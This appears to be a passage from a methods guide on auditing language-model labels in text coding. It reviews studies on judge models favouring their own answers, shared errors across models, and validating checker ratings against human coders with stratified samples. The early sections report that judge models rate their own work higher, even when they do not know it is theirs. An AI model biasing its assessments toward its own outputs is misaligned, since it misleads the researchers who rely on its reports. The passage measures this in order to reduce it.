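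The findings held when the researchers controlled for answer length, changed the form of the regression or used other models' scores as the reference. The human ratings are the weak point. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement corrected for chance was low, at 0.28, where 1 is perfect. If a judge model scores its own answers higher for a real merit that the raters missed, the regression counts the difference as bias.

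Newer models still prefer their own free text. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The figure ranged from 0.32 for Qwen3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the average by only 0.09 positions, so the preference does not depend on knowing this.

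Ranks may not predict audit ratings well, though. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5. Part of that difference may be because Terra scores all answers more strictly, which the scores did not control for. Ansari and colleagues also had no human ratings to compare against, so they could not rule out that a judge was right about its own answers and the others were wrong.

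It is doubtful whether any of this applies to a label such as REPAIR, which has no style for a model to prefer. The closest direct test is *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The wording was therefore the same for every model, but their choices differed enough for a simple program to identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance. All ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7.

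On average, self-preference nearly disappeared when the author was hidden. After correction for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the average difference was 0.003 points across eight judges. The researchers had excluded two others that gave almost everything the same score. Individual judges varied, so an average near zero doesn't rule out self-preference in a particular model.

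The same selections scored 0.43 points higher when the prompt described them as "your own selection" than when it attributed them to "another language model", whether or not the description was true. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised its scores for work described as its own, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered its scores for work described as another model's. On research proposals, describing the work as the judge's own raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score.

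Chae and colleagues' result applies only tentatively to codebook labels, because a selection of story elements has no correct answer. It suggests that researchers can avoid most self-preference when auditing short labels by not telling the checker who assigned them. Including a rationale would show the checker the model's own prose again, which is another reason to leave it out.

Even when a model doesn't know which labels are its own, if it misreads the codebook it will pass labels that fit its misreading. A researcher with labels from two models can measure the combined effect of self-preference and repeated misreading by counting how many labels that human coders judge wrong the checker passes from each model. Suppose it passes 45 of its own 100 errors and 20 of the other model's 100. Either effect may explain the difference, but the cause hardly matters for choosing a checker because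 25 more errors go unflagged either way.

### Repeated runs of one model

Running the same prompt several times may look like asking several coders. With people, this can work very well. If each coder is right with probability p and they make mistakes independently, then m coders who all give the same answer to a yes-or-no question are right with probability

p^m / (p^m + (1 − p)^m)

If three coders work independently, are each right 80% of the time and all choose the same one of two labels, the probability that the label is right is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 98%. This calculation doesn't apply to repeated runs of one model, which aren't independent because they can all contain the same misreading.

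In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined wrong answers to trivia and science questions that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. A score that measured how much the samples varied detected other errors well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but fell to between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated errors, roughly chance level or worse. P(True), for which the same model judges its finished answer, did somewhat better on the repeated errors, at 0.53 to 0.75.

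Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many, or slightly more, that repeated across samples. As models improve, repeated runs may therefore catch a smaller share of the models' errors.

An early test on real labels had already found little benefit from repetition. In *Decoding Unstructured Text*, Boehnke, Pontikes and Bhargava (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decide whether 1,022 press-release headlines were about a corporate acquisition. The models labelled each headline up to 25 times and stated their confidence as a percentage. The researchers kept only the headlines on which all runs agreed and correlated the models' labels with the researchers' own. Adding more runs alone did not measurably change the correlation. Among student assistants, by contrast, it rose from around 0.5 or 0.6 with two or three readers to above 0.7 with five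 or six.

Repetition did help when Boehnke and colleagues also required an average stated confidence of 100%, with 25 runs raising the correlation by about 0.15. The models' confidence clustered near 100%, so the repeats probably made a coarse rating finer, since a single run below 100% was enough to exclude a headline. But the rule left about 450 more headlines without an accepted label than having no confidence threshold did. The researchers had also dropped 133 headlines on which their own experts disagreed, and those would be among the hardest cases for an audit.

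### Errors that different models share

A different model may avoid many of the first model's repeated misreadings, but models also share errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B made the same consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B kept giving the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options.

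The two figures measure different things. Tan and colleagues' 9.6% counts all of Qwen's repeated errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly. A trivia question also has countless possible wrong answers. A codebook is closer to a multiple-choice test, and with a yes-or-no code, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer.

Suppose a second model relabels the 1,000 texts in the running example and flags every label that differs from its own. If it also gets 50 of the 100 mislabelled texts wrong, and picks the same wrong label for 60% of those 50, it will miss 30 errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At that rate, the second model would miss 43 or 44 errors.

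Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. The two best models available may therefore be less independent than one would expect of models from different companies. Using a weaker model as the checker isn't a good solution, because a judge cannot credit a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself. Kim and colleagues' judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, and in an audit a weaker checker would likewise flag more correct labels.

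Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. If the errors of k models have an average correlation of r, the panel contains about as much independent evidence as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models chose among three labels, and r was 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were right on 29% of the items and wrong on 5.1%, where independence would have predicted less than one item in the whole set. If they gave the same wrong label each time, then 15% of the unanimous labels were wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the value of ten open models at 3.5 independent judges and reports that changing the model family, the style of prompt or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

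A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. On the Colombian law questions, the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

So when nine models out of ten agree on a label, that doesn't mean it has a 90% chance of being correct. Agreement can still help to rank labels for review, and the combined score in Farr and colleagues' comparison was the best on average. But on a hard codebook, the models may disagree too often for this ranking to save much work. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), the models agreed less with one another than two human coders did on all six features of rituals. Some disagreement may also reflect different defensible readings, and *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic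 Turn* (2026) suggests keeping that variation instead of forcing a single majority label.

### Sending conflicts to a human judge

Researchers can also use disagreement between models to choose which items a person checks. Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, used this approach to turn French medical directories from 1887 to 1906 into records with fields such as name, address and consulting hours. Two models from different companies read each page. The system accepts a field if both models give the same text for it; otherwise, a human judge looks at the page and both versions and decides. A second pair of models with its own judge does the same work separately, and a final reviewer settles the differences between the two results.

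Yi tested the design on one page with 380 fields. The single models had word error rates between 4.4% and 14.1%. After the human judges' decisions, the two systems' rates were 3.0% and 0.8%, and after the final review the rate was 0.3%. The judges handled 18% and 26% of the fields, and the reviewer corrected another 4%. One judge had accidentally left a whole entry blank, which the reviewer noticed through the comparison with the other system. With only one pair of models and one judge, the entry would have stayed blank.

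The design depends on the models making independent errors. The first pair had error rates of 8.7% and 4.4%, so if their errors were independent, both models would be wrong on about 0.4% of the fields, and rarely in the same way. But something on the page can lead several models to the same error. Three of the four models misread a hyphen in the name Taibout as a letter and wrote "Taitbout". The first pair agreed on this version, the second pair's judge chose it too, and the error reached the final data. An ambiguous rule in a codebook could likewise lead models and people to the same error.

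On a larger set of 13,595 fields, the models in each pair agreed on about 86% to 88%. That figure is inflated because Yi had first removed 150 of 210 columns of text, using criteria that included low agreement. Before that, the pairs agreed on 75% to 80%. A check of 60 accepted fields found no errors, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be almost 5%.

Two models rarely make the same error when extracting an address, because they can misread it in dozens of ways, but they often do when choosing among a handful of labels. Checking whether two models agree is therefore better suited to extracting names, dates or amounts than to assigning yes-or-no codes. If a researcher does use this method for codes, people should also check a good-sized random sample of the labels on which the models agree.

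### When to use each arrangement

Rating labels in the same conversation usually saves little over a fresh call, because the whole conversation goes back to the model with the second message. The main reasons to do it are that it is convenient in an ordinary chat window and may catch slips.

Using the same model in a fresh call is reasonable when the researcher can use only one model, for instance because confidential texts must stay on a local computer. This works best when most errors are slips. If a small sample shows that the errors come from one misread rule, rewriting the rule and relabelling the texts will probably help more than an audit.

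If you can choose any model, a strong one from another company is the best default. It needs the same number of calls as a self-check, and the evidence from problems with definite correct answers favours it. A cheap, weak checker can cost more overall because someone has to review its false alarms. At one minute per label, every 100 extra false alarms add an hour and 40 minutes of review.

Using several models makes sense when missed errors matter a lot and calls are cheap. Each additional model adds 1,000 calls in the running example, and the added benefit shrinks quickly. With the correlation from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, two models are worth 1.4 independent judges, three are worth 1.7, and no number of models is worth more than 2.6. The full double triangle needs four model outputs for every item and ideally three people, so it is best kept for data that must be nearly free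 of errors, such as reference labels for testing other systems.

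## Testing the ratings against human coders

Audit ratings that work well for one codebook may be useless for another, so researchers should test them on their own labels before relying on them. The test compares the ratings with human verdicts on a few hundred labels. At least two people have to read the text behind each label carefully, so the test is usually the most expensive part of an audit, though it costs far less than checking the whole set.

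### Drawing the sample

A plain random sample can include too few low-rated labels to measure their accuracy. In the running example, 200 labels drawn at random would include only about 15 of the 75 with the lowest ratings. The usual remedy is to sort the labels into bands by rating and draw at random within each band. *A Confidence-Diversity Framework for Calibrating AI Judgement in Accessible Qualitative Coding Tasks* (2025) sampled 20% of the labels from every review tier, 1,242 in all, including the tier that its system accepted automatically. An audit test also has to sample the labels that the checker passed, because any wrong labels it missed are among them.

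Suppose the checker rated the 1,000 labels from 0 to 20, as in the audit prompt for the council messages, and flagged everything rated 12 or lower. The researcher splits the labels into four bands (0–6, 7–12, 13–14 and 15–20), draws 50 from each, and shuffles the 200 so that their order doesn't reveal the band.

### What the coders see

The coders get the text and the codebook but not the rating. A coder who knows that the checker gave a label 3 out of 20 will look harder for a fault in it.

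It is harder to decide whether to show the coders the label. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), two experts judged texts without seeing either the original label or the model's. This is the cleanest design, because seeing a label can pull coders towards accepting it, but it is slower. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first corrected a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 pieces of text and then labelled without seeing the model's choices. Labelling blind took about 50% longer, and agreement fell only slightly.

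Coders usually need practice first. In the validation for Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025), three people independently labelled 11 conversations, settled their differences, and then labelled 100 more on their own. Practice texts should be left out of the test sample because the coders have already discussed them.

The comparison also depends on who the coders are. Nahum and colleagues hired crowd workers with minimal qualifications to judge whether one text was factually consistent with another. The workers' kappa was 0.07, barely better than chance. Labels like these would be mostly noise, so they couldn't be used to judge a checker.

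### Measuring agreement and settling differences

The researcher computes the coders' agreement from their first, independent verdicts. Nahum and colleagues' experts initially agreed on 75.7% of 222 examples, with a kappa of 0.49. After they discussed their differences, agreement rose to 93.2% and kappa to 0.85. The second kappa mostly reflects compromise between the two experts, so the first is a better measure of how hard the task was for careful readers.

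Even experts can disagree widely at first. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two people with backgrounds in AI research classified ten reports of harm involving AI systems. They rated each incident's severity for ten types of harm, which gave 100 ratings, and assigned each incident a risk level under the EU's AI Act. The pilot measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which suits ordered categories because it penalizes each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. A disagreement between 1 and 4 therefore counts nine times as much as one between 1 and 2. The weighted kappa was 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for the risk level.

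The experts then agreed on consensus labels, and the researchers compared eight models' labels with those. On harm severity, several models matched the consensus at least as well as the two experts had matched each other. A model could do this and still be worse than either expert. If two people disagree on 20 of 100 items and each gives way on half of those, each differs from the consensus on only 10, while a model that matches the consensus as well as they matched each other differs on 20.

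On the EU risk level, four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. After the researchers clarified the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five classifications in the pilot, but they tested the new prompt on the same ten incidents, where one changed answer moves raw agreement by 10 points. The pilot tested labels and collected no audit ratings. It is mainly useful for an audit because it shows that the reference labels may be unreliable. With a human kappa near 0.3, many of the checker's apparent errors would depend on which expert prevailed in the discussion.

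When coders disagree, they can discuss the case, as the MIT experts did, or pass it to someone else. *A Confidence-Diversity Framework* used three coders, whose kappa was 0.82, and sent items without a two-person majority to two senior scholars. In either case, it helps to keep the first verdicts and a note of what decided each case, because the reasons for a disagreement matter later.

### From the sample to the full set

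Suppose that the coders' final verdicts on the 200 labels are as follows:

| Rating | Labels in the full set | Labels sampled | Wrong in the sample | Accuracy | Estimated wrong labels in the full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 75 | 50 | 33 | 34% | 49.5 |
| 7–12 | 140 | 50 | 11 | 78% | 30.8 |
| 13–14 | 96 | 50 | 3 | 94% | 5.8 |
| 15–20 | 689 | 50 | 1 | 98% | 13.8 |

Each figure in the last column is the number of wrong labels in the sample multiplied by the size of the band and divided by 50. The estimates add up to about 100 wrong labels, of which about 80 are in the two flagged bands, so the estimated sensitivity is 80%. The flagged bands also contain about 135 of the 900 correct labels, a false-alarm rate of 15%.

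Without this weighting, the results would be much too high, because the sample contains far more low-rated labels than the full set does. In the raw sample, the checker flagged 44 of the 48 wrong labels (92%) and 56 of the 152 correct ones (37%).

The weighting works even if the ratings are poorly calibrated because, as Choi and colleagues explain, the ratings only divide the labels into groups, and the estimate relies on random drawing within each group. If the researcher had picked the 200 labels by hand, the 152 correct ones would be compatible with any overall accuracy from 15.2% (if all the unread labels were wrong) to 95.2% (if they were all correct).

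The same counts give a rough AUROC of 0.87. If one correct and one incorrect label are drawn at random from the full set, the correct label is in a higher band about 79% of the time and in the same band about 16% of the time, with each tie counted as half a win. The exact ratings would give a more precise figure, but each label would still have to be given its band's weight.

The table also shows that ratings of 7 to 12 out of 20 were too low. They represent a 35% to 60% probability that a label is correct, but 78% of the sampled labels in that band were correct. If the researcher flagged only labels rated 6 or lower, reviewers would read 75 labels instead of 215, and about two thirds of those 75 would be wrong. But the check would find only half of the errors in the set.

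A threshold chosen this way needs to be tested on other labels, because it may fit chance features of the sample. Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, chose a threshold on a small human-labelled subset and applied it to the rest of the data. They tried subsets of 5%, 10% and 15% and found 10% sufficient for their set of 1,034 search queries paired with clarifying questions. The self-rated confidence that their models produced while labelling was poorly calibrated, which is another reason to set the threshold from human labels.

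### How uncertain a band of 50 labels is

Fifty labels give only a rough estimate of a band's accuracy. If 45 of them are correct, the estimate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. If 40 are correct, the estimate is 80%, with an interval of about 66% to 90%. These are Clopper–Pearson intervals, which Nahum and colleagues also used, and they contain the true value at least 95% of the time. Two bands with measured accuracies of 80% and 90% may therefore have the same true accuracy.

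Uncertainty shrinks slowly as the sample grows. In an example from *LLM_annotate* (2026), a software package for labelling fictional characters, a researcher judged 95 of 100 labels completely correct, with an interval of 89% to 98%. With 180 correct labels out of 200, the interval is about 85% to 94%, so checking four times as many labels halves the uncertainty compared with 45 correct out of 50.

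Sensitivity is even less certain, because a large band of highly rated labels can contain many errors that a sample misses. In the table above, the one wrong label found in the top band represents about 14 in the full set. The estimated sensitivity would have been 93% if the sample from that band had contained no wrong labels, and 71% if it had contained two. Even with 14 wrong labels in the band, about one sample in three would contain none.

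The researcher can reduce this problem by reading more labels from the top band. With 200 of them instead of 50, each additional error would change the estimated sensitivity by about 3 points instead of 10. The researcher can read fewer of the flagged labels, unless the aim is to measure accuracy in each low band. To get a confidence interval for a weighted estimate, the researcher can resample the labels within each band thousands of times, with replacement, and see how much the estimate varies.

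### GPT-4o checks its own codes

Dunivin and colleagues ran one of the most complete tests of a model checking its own labels. They used emails from the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. New projects there go through a probationary period, after which senior members discuss by email whether each project is ready. The labels were six codes for the reasons members give, such as "mentor engagement", which applies when an email describes how well a project's mentors have done their work.

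GPT-4o read each email once per code, decided whether the code applied and gave a short reason. The researchers first compared its decisions with those of two experts on 120 emails. They measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of assigned codes that are right with the share of applicable codes that the model finds, and is 1 for a perfect match. The scores were between 0.74 and 1.00. But on the full set, GPT-4o assigned several codes more often than this test had suggested, so one of the researchers read 60 coded emails for each code. The share of wrong codes ranged from 8% for corporate involvement to 53% for mentor engagement. The first test was probably too small to reveal these errors, since the mentor code applied to only about eight of its 120 emails.

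The errors fell into two groups. In some, GPT-4o misread the definition, for instance by coding an email for mentor engagement because its author mentioned being a mentor. In others, the email discussed whether a criterion should matter without applying it to the project.

The second call, in which GPT-4o re-examined its own codes, covered the four codes with the most errors. Its prompt included the definition and a description of both groups of errors. GPT-4o was to reject a code only if none of the reasons for it held up. The researchers put this rule in the prompt twice because GPT-4o tended to reject a code when just one of several reasons was weak. It sometimes did so even with the repeated rule.

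The published rates allow an approximate reconstruction of the counts:

| Code | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, passed | Correct, rejected | Correct, passed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor engagement | 27 | 5 | 7 | 21 | 0.60 |
| Technical and market | 21 | 7 | 2 | 30 | 0.70 |
| Cultural alignment | 12 | 4 | 3 | 41 | 0.69 |
| Policy compliance | 7 | 5 | 0 | 48 | 0.69 |
| All four | 67 | 21 | 12 | 140 | |

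The kappas compare GPT-4o's verdicts with the researcher's. GPT-4o rejected about 12 of the correct codes (8%) and passed about 21 of the wrong ones (24%), so overall it flagged too few codes. If the 240 emails are treated as one sample, the 95% intervals for these rates are roughly 4% to 13% and 15% to 34%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

However, the counts depend on how common errors are. About 37% of these codes were wrong, compared with 10% of the labels in the running example. At the same two rates, GPT-4o would flag about 71 of the 900 correct labels in that example and pass about 24 of the 100 wrong ones, so it would look conservative by count.

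The human check in this test was weaker than the procedure above because a single researcher judged the emails and read GPT-4o's reasons while doing so. The researcher was supposed to decide from the email alone and use the reasons only to find the relevant passage, but the researchers acknowledge that the reasons may still have influenced the verdicts. They also wrote the second prompt after studying the errors in these same emails, so agreement could be lower on new ones. GPT-4o re-examined only the codes it had assigned, so the test could not show whether it would find codes it had missed.

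The second step improved the weakest codes. Of the 60 emails coded for mentor engagement, about 28 were coded correctly. After the check, about 26 emails kept the code, 21 of them correctly, so the share of correct codes rose from 47% to 81%. The check also removed the code from about seven emails that should have kept it.

Dunivin and colleagues then estimated how the whole process would do on ordinary emails. They measured how common each code was in a new random sample of 150 and combined this with the results for the 60 coded emails:

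| Code | Kappa before | Kappa after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor engagement | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Technical and market | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Cultural alignment | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Policy compliance | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The gains for the first two codes are large but are based mostly on the earlier emails. In the new sample, GPT-4o assigned the mentor code to only seven emails before the check and five after it.

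### Other tests of ratings and verdicts

Few studies have people judge the same labels that a model has rated, and their results differ. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts reviewed the 40 decisions about information from clinical trial plans in which a model had the least confidence. They confirmed 35 of these, and all 24 in a random sample of the other decisions. If the 40 had been flagged as likely errors, seven out of eight flags would have been false alarms. But the samples are too small to show that low confidence predicted errors. The confidence intervals for the share confirmed are about 73% to 96% for the low-confidence decisions and 86% to 100% for the others.

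Circo's test with hospital notes has a larger sample, although the model stated its confidence along with each code instead of in a separate audit. If a researcher flagged every code with a stated confidence of 0.8 or lower, they would wrongly flag about 19% of the correct codes and miss 27% of the wrong ones. The pattern is close to the running example's, with over-flags far outnumbering under-flags but not occurring at a higher rate.

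A model's second judgement can also be uninformative. In one test in *JABER* (2026), models chose the better of two answers to an instruction and then judged their choice again, with human preferences as the reference. On review, they supported 68.8% of the correct choices and 68.5% of the wrong ones. The sample contained only 18 wrong choices, so the ratings might have some value that the test could not detect.

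There is more evidence on models that check other people's labels. Two reviewers corrected the logic datasets for Brunello and colleagues without seeing the models' verdicts. They initially disagreed about the correctness of 9.1% of the translations in the first dataset, FOLIO, and settled these cases by discussion. Gemma 4 31B answered "no" to only about 3% of FOLIO's correct translations, and more than 97% of those it approved were correct. The 3% figure understates how many correct translations it flagged, because "?" also sends a translation to a reviewer. Gemma approved about half of the dataset, but about 57% of the translations were correct, so it must have flagged roughly 15% of the correct ones if "?" counts as a flag. Some of those were ambiguous sentences, for which "?" was the right answer.

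OpenAI's o3 was much stricter when it judged whether captions matched images in *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026). On one collection of photographs, it rejected 35% of the pairs that an expert accepted. On another set of images, it agreed with the human majority on 82.6% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.65. GPT-4o did markedly worse on that second set, mostly because it rejected correct pairs. Yet it had accepted too many of its own codes for the Apache emails, so a researcher can't predict from the model alone whether it will be too strict or too lenient.

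Some studies report only whether checking improved the final labels. Liu and colleagues cite a 58% rise in kappa when Ahtisham and colleagues had models verify their own or each other's labels. Such an increase shows that the corrections did more good than harm, but not how many correct labels the models flagged as doubtful.

### When experts sided with the models

All the tests above count the human verdict as correct. A 2024 study by Nahum and colleagues gave an early warning against this, because the human labels were often wrong where they differed from the models' answers. The researchers took 640 examples from four established datasets, in which each label records whether one text is factually consistent with another. Four models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, relabelled every example with four different prompts. The researchers used the average probability that the models gave each label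 as a confidence score. Where the models' combined answer differed from the original label, two experts decided which was correct.

The models' combined answer differed from the original label on 17.5% to 39.4% of the examples, depending on the dataset. Going by the published percentages, there were about 182 such cases, and the experts found the original label wrong in about 84 of them. So the original label was right slightly more often than the models were in these cases. But when the models' confidence exceeded 95%, more than two thirds of the original labels they disagreed with were wrong. Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's measured accuracy from 73% to 83%.

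The experts reviewed only the labels that the models disagreed with, and every label that the models accepted was counted as correct. The study could therefore find labels that the models flagged wrongly, but not errors that they missed (under-flags). For the same reason, the error rates of 6% to 21% that it reports for the four datasets are minimums. The models are now old, but the same problem would arise with any model if people reread only the disputed labels.

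### Why the checker and the coders disagree

A disagreement can come from the model, the coders, the codebook or the text, and each needs a different response. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, use a fixed order of questions to separate the causes. They group disagreements by pattern, such as a model repeatedly confusing one category with another. For each pattern they read five texts, or up to ten if the cause remains unclear. They first ask whether the codebook settles the case. If it does, either the model or the reference label is wrong. If it doesn't, they ask whether clearer wording could settle it without changing the concept. Their method is for labels assigned by a model, but a researcher can apply the same questions to a checker's verdicts.

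A model error occurs when the codebook clearly supports the human verdict. In the council example, a checker that passes REPAIR for the missing bench has not applied Rule 2. Only these errors are a reason to change the model or its prompt. If most of the errors are of this kind, the researcher can take the measured rates at face value.

In other cases the model's label is the one that follows the codebook. Suppose a resident writes, "Your clerk was rude to me, and I still need somebody to fix the streetlight." A coder who chooses COMPLAINT has forgotten Rule 1. Coders can also misunderstand a whole task. *Auto-Features* (2026), which presents a collection of car advertisements, compared 44 annotators' work with a model's labels. Two annotators stood out with kappas of 0.03 and 0.23, well below the 0.64 that was typical between people. A manual review confirmed that both had misread the task.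 One had linked the word "alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel. The model's labels were only grounds for suspicion, and the manual review was essential because one kappa came from six records and the other from 24.

Careful annotators also make errors of this kind. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), the researchers judged passages that models or people had marked as containing a particular fault or propaganda technique, without knowing who had marked them. They accepted 49.5% of the models' annotations and 45.3% of the human ones. Liu and colleagues' expert, who also didn't know which codes were human, had no clear preference, choosing the human set over the model's in 51.5% of the decided cases, even though people agreed with the models much less than with one another.

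When coders correct the reference, they should also reread some labels on which they and the checker agreed. If they reread only the disagreements, every correction moves the reference towards the checker, so the checker's results can only improve. Mixing the two groups without telling the coders which is which removes most of this advantage.

Better wording may settle a case that the codebook leaves open. The council codebook has a rule for complaints that include a request for a repair, but none for complaints that include a request for a new bench. Extending Rule 1 would close the gap. Tai and Li found a similar gap in a codebook for news reports of political violence in Pakistan. Its definition of assassination required deliberate targeting, but a clarification told coders to use the label whenever a body was found with bullet wounds. Llama 3.3 70B labeled 30% of the reports that belonged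 under "other" as assassination. Tai and Li limited the clarification to victims who had been singled out, and they stated when "other" applies. On 1,045 new reports, the F1 for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54.

People depend on such unwritten rules too. Tai and Li cite a codebook on how politicians claim credit for EU decisions. Its original coders, who had trained together, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (similar to kappa, but it allows for more than two coders). Independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. The clearer codebook that Nakamura and colleagues tested raised alpha among their three coders from about 0.27 to 0.64.

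Clarifying a codebook to improve one model's labels may make another model's labels worse. Tai and Li revised one category of the EU codebook to correct errors that Gemma 4 31B was making. Gemma's F1 for that category rose by 0.044 on new texts, but Llama's fell by 0.029. After changing a codebook, researchers therefore have to rerun the labelling and the audit with the models they plan to use, and the coders have to judge the affected labels again.

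Some texts would remain disputed under any reasonable codebook. "When will the light on Elm Street be working again?" may be a question about a date or a polite request for a repair, and no coding rule can determine which the resident meant. Nakamura and colleagues found that models and people have trouble with the same texts. They had 13 models and three coders label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, then compared the models with one coder at a time. In the seven studies with the highest agreement among human coders, the models matched that coder on about 89% of texts when the other two coders agreed, but only 66% when they differed.

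When texts that permit two labels are given only one reference label, some sensible doubts are counted as false alarms. If 45 of the 135 over-flags in the running example concern such texts, and no other text is ambiguous, setting those 45 aside lowers the false-alarm rate from 15% to 90 out of 855, or about 10.5%. The researcher should report both rates, and the coders should decide which texts are ambiguous before they see the ratings. Otherwise they could easily excuse the checker's mistakes by calling every difficult text ambiguous.

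## Why checks doubt correct labels, and when they miss wrong ones

Researchers who test a model as a checker often call it conservative, but they do not all mean the same thing. A check is conservative by count if the correct labels it flags outnumber the wrong labels it passes. It is conservative by rate if its false-alarm rate is higher than its miss rate (the share of wrong labels it passes, or 100% minus sensitivity). It is conservative in its ratings if the average audit rating is lower than the share of labels that are correct.

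The checker in the running example is conservative by count but not by rate, and its ratings could be too high or too low on average. If it rated each of the 785 passed labels at 100% and each of the 215 flagged labels at 60%, the average would be 91.4%, slightly above the true accuracy of 90%, even though over-flags outnumber under-flags by almost seven to one.

### How the share of wrong labels affects the count

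Even when a checker's accuracy stays the same, its mix of errors depends on how many labels are correct. For example, a checker might flag 15% of correct labels and pass 15% of wrong ones. If 900 of 1,000 labels are correct, it produces 135 over-flags (correct labels flagged) and 15 under-flags (wrong labels passed). If 500 are correct, it produces 75 of each. If 990 are correct, it produces about 149 over-flags and one or two under-flags, and only about 5% of its flags point to real errors.

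In general, let a be the share of labels that are correct, f the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate. Over-flags outnumber under-flags when a × f is greater than (1 − a) × m, which is the same as

a > m / (m + f)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. It is 50% for the checker with equal rates and 0.20 / 0.35, or about 57%, for the running example. Most researchers would relabel a set of labels that was less than 57% correct instead of auditing it, so the running example's checker would look conservative by count in nearly any audit they would run.

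*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the same result for models that grade answers. The share of answers an imperfect grader accepts overstates true accuracy when accuracy is low and understates it when accuracy is high. In the paper's example, the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, and these errors cancel out when accuracy is 75%.

Whether a model seems to flag too many labels or too few depends partly on how many of the labels are wrong. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, Shrestha (2026) replaced the manufacturer's name in about half of 500 Amazon listings and had GPT-4o-mini decide whether each name was right. The published figures imply that the model flagged 43 of the 256 correct names and passed 39 of the 244 wrong ones, so the two kinds of error were similar in both number and rate. At the same rates, if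 900 of 1,000 listings had correct names, the model would flag 151 correct names and pass 16 wrong ones, which would make it look very conservative.

Rare errors also help to explain why most of the official answers flagged in one audit of test questions were judged correct. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) examined eight sets of cybersecurity questions that researchers use to compare models. They flagged a question when at least half of the models with readable answers chose the same answer and it differed from the official one. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of the 1,140 flagged questions against authoritative sources. It found the official answer correct for 653 and wrong for 254, and could not decide on the other 91. Two people reviewed 50 of these decisions and confirmed 46.

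About two thirds of the checked flags were false alarms, but the filter flagged only 2.3% of the 48,662 questions. If nine in ten official answers are right, its false-alarm rate was very low, about 2% at most. Its miss rate is unknown because nobody checked the unflagged questions. If 2% of all the official answers were wrong, or about 970, the filter would have missed roughly 700 of them. That is more than the 653 correct answers it is known to have flagged, so the filter might not be conservative even by the number of errors.

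Unlike an audit rating, this filter compares a fixed answer with the answers of several models, so a false alarm occurs when those models share a mistake. No model judged an existing label until the second step. The result that still applies to audits is that low flag precision alone does not show that a checker is too strict.

### Prompts that ask for a fault

The wording of the prompt, unlike the share of wrong labels, can explain why some checkers have a high false-alarm rate. In Anthropic's tool Anthropic Insights, Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the same questions about each one. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns researchers that if they ask for a critique of a conversation in which Claude behaved well, Claude will find something to criticise, however small, and state it plainly.

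The same thing can happen with a harmless question. In a hypothetical example from the guidance, a researcher asks about each user's attitude to running. Claude infers that a user dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations, which it takes as a sign that they prefer sitting still. Anthropic recommends adding an answer such as "nothing notable", or first using a separate classifier to select the conversations worth asking about. This is practical advice from people who run the tool, and it includes no error rates for such questions.

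In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested a similar kind of check. They asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, to review the statistics in short claims. Some claims were sound, and others contained impossible figures, such as a confidence interval far too narrow for the sample size. All six models criticised every sound claim, so counting any criticism as a flag would give a false-alarm rate of 100% and make the check worthless.

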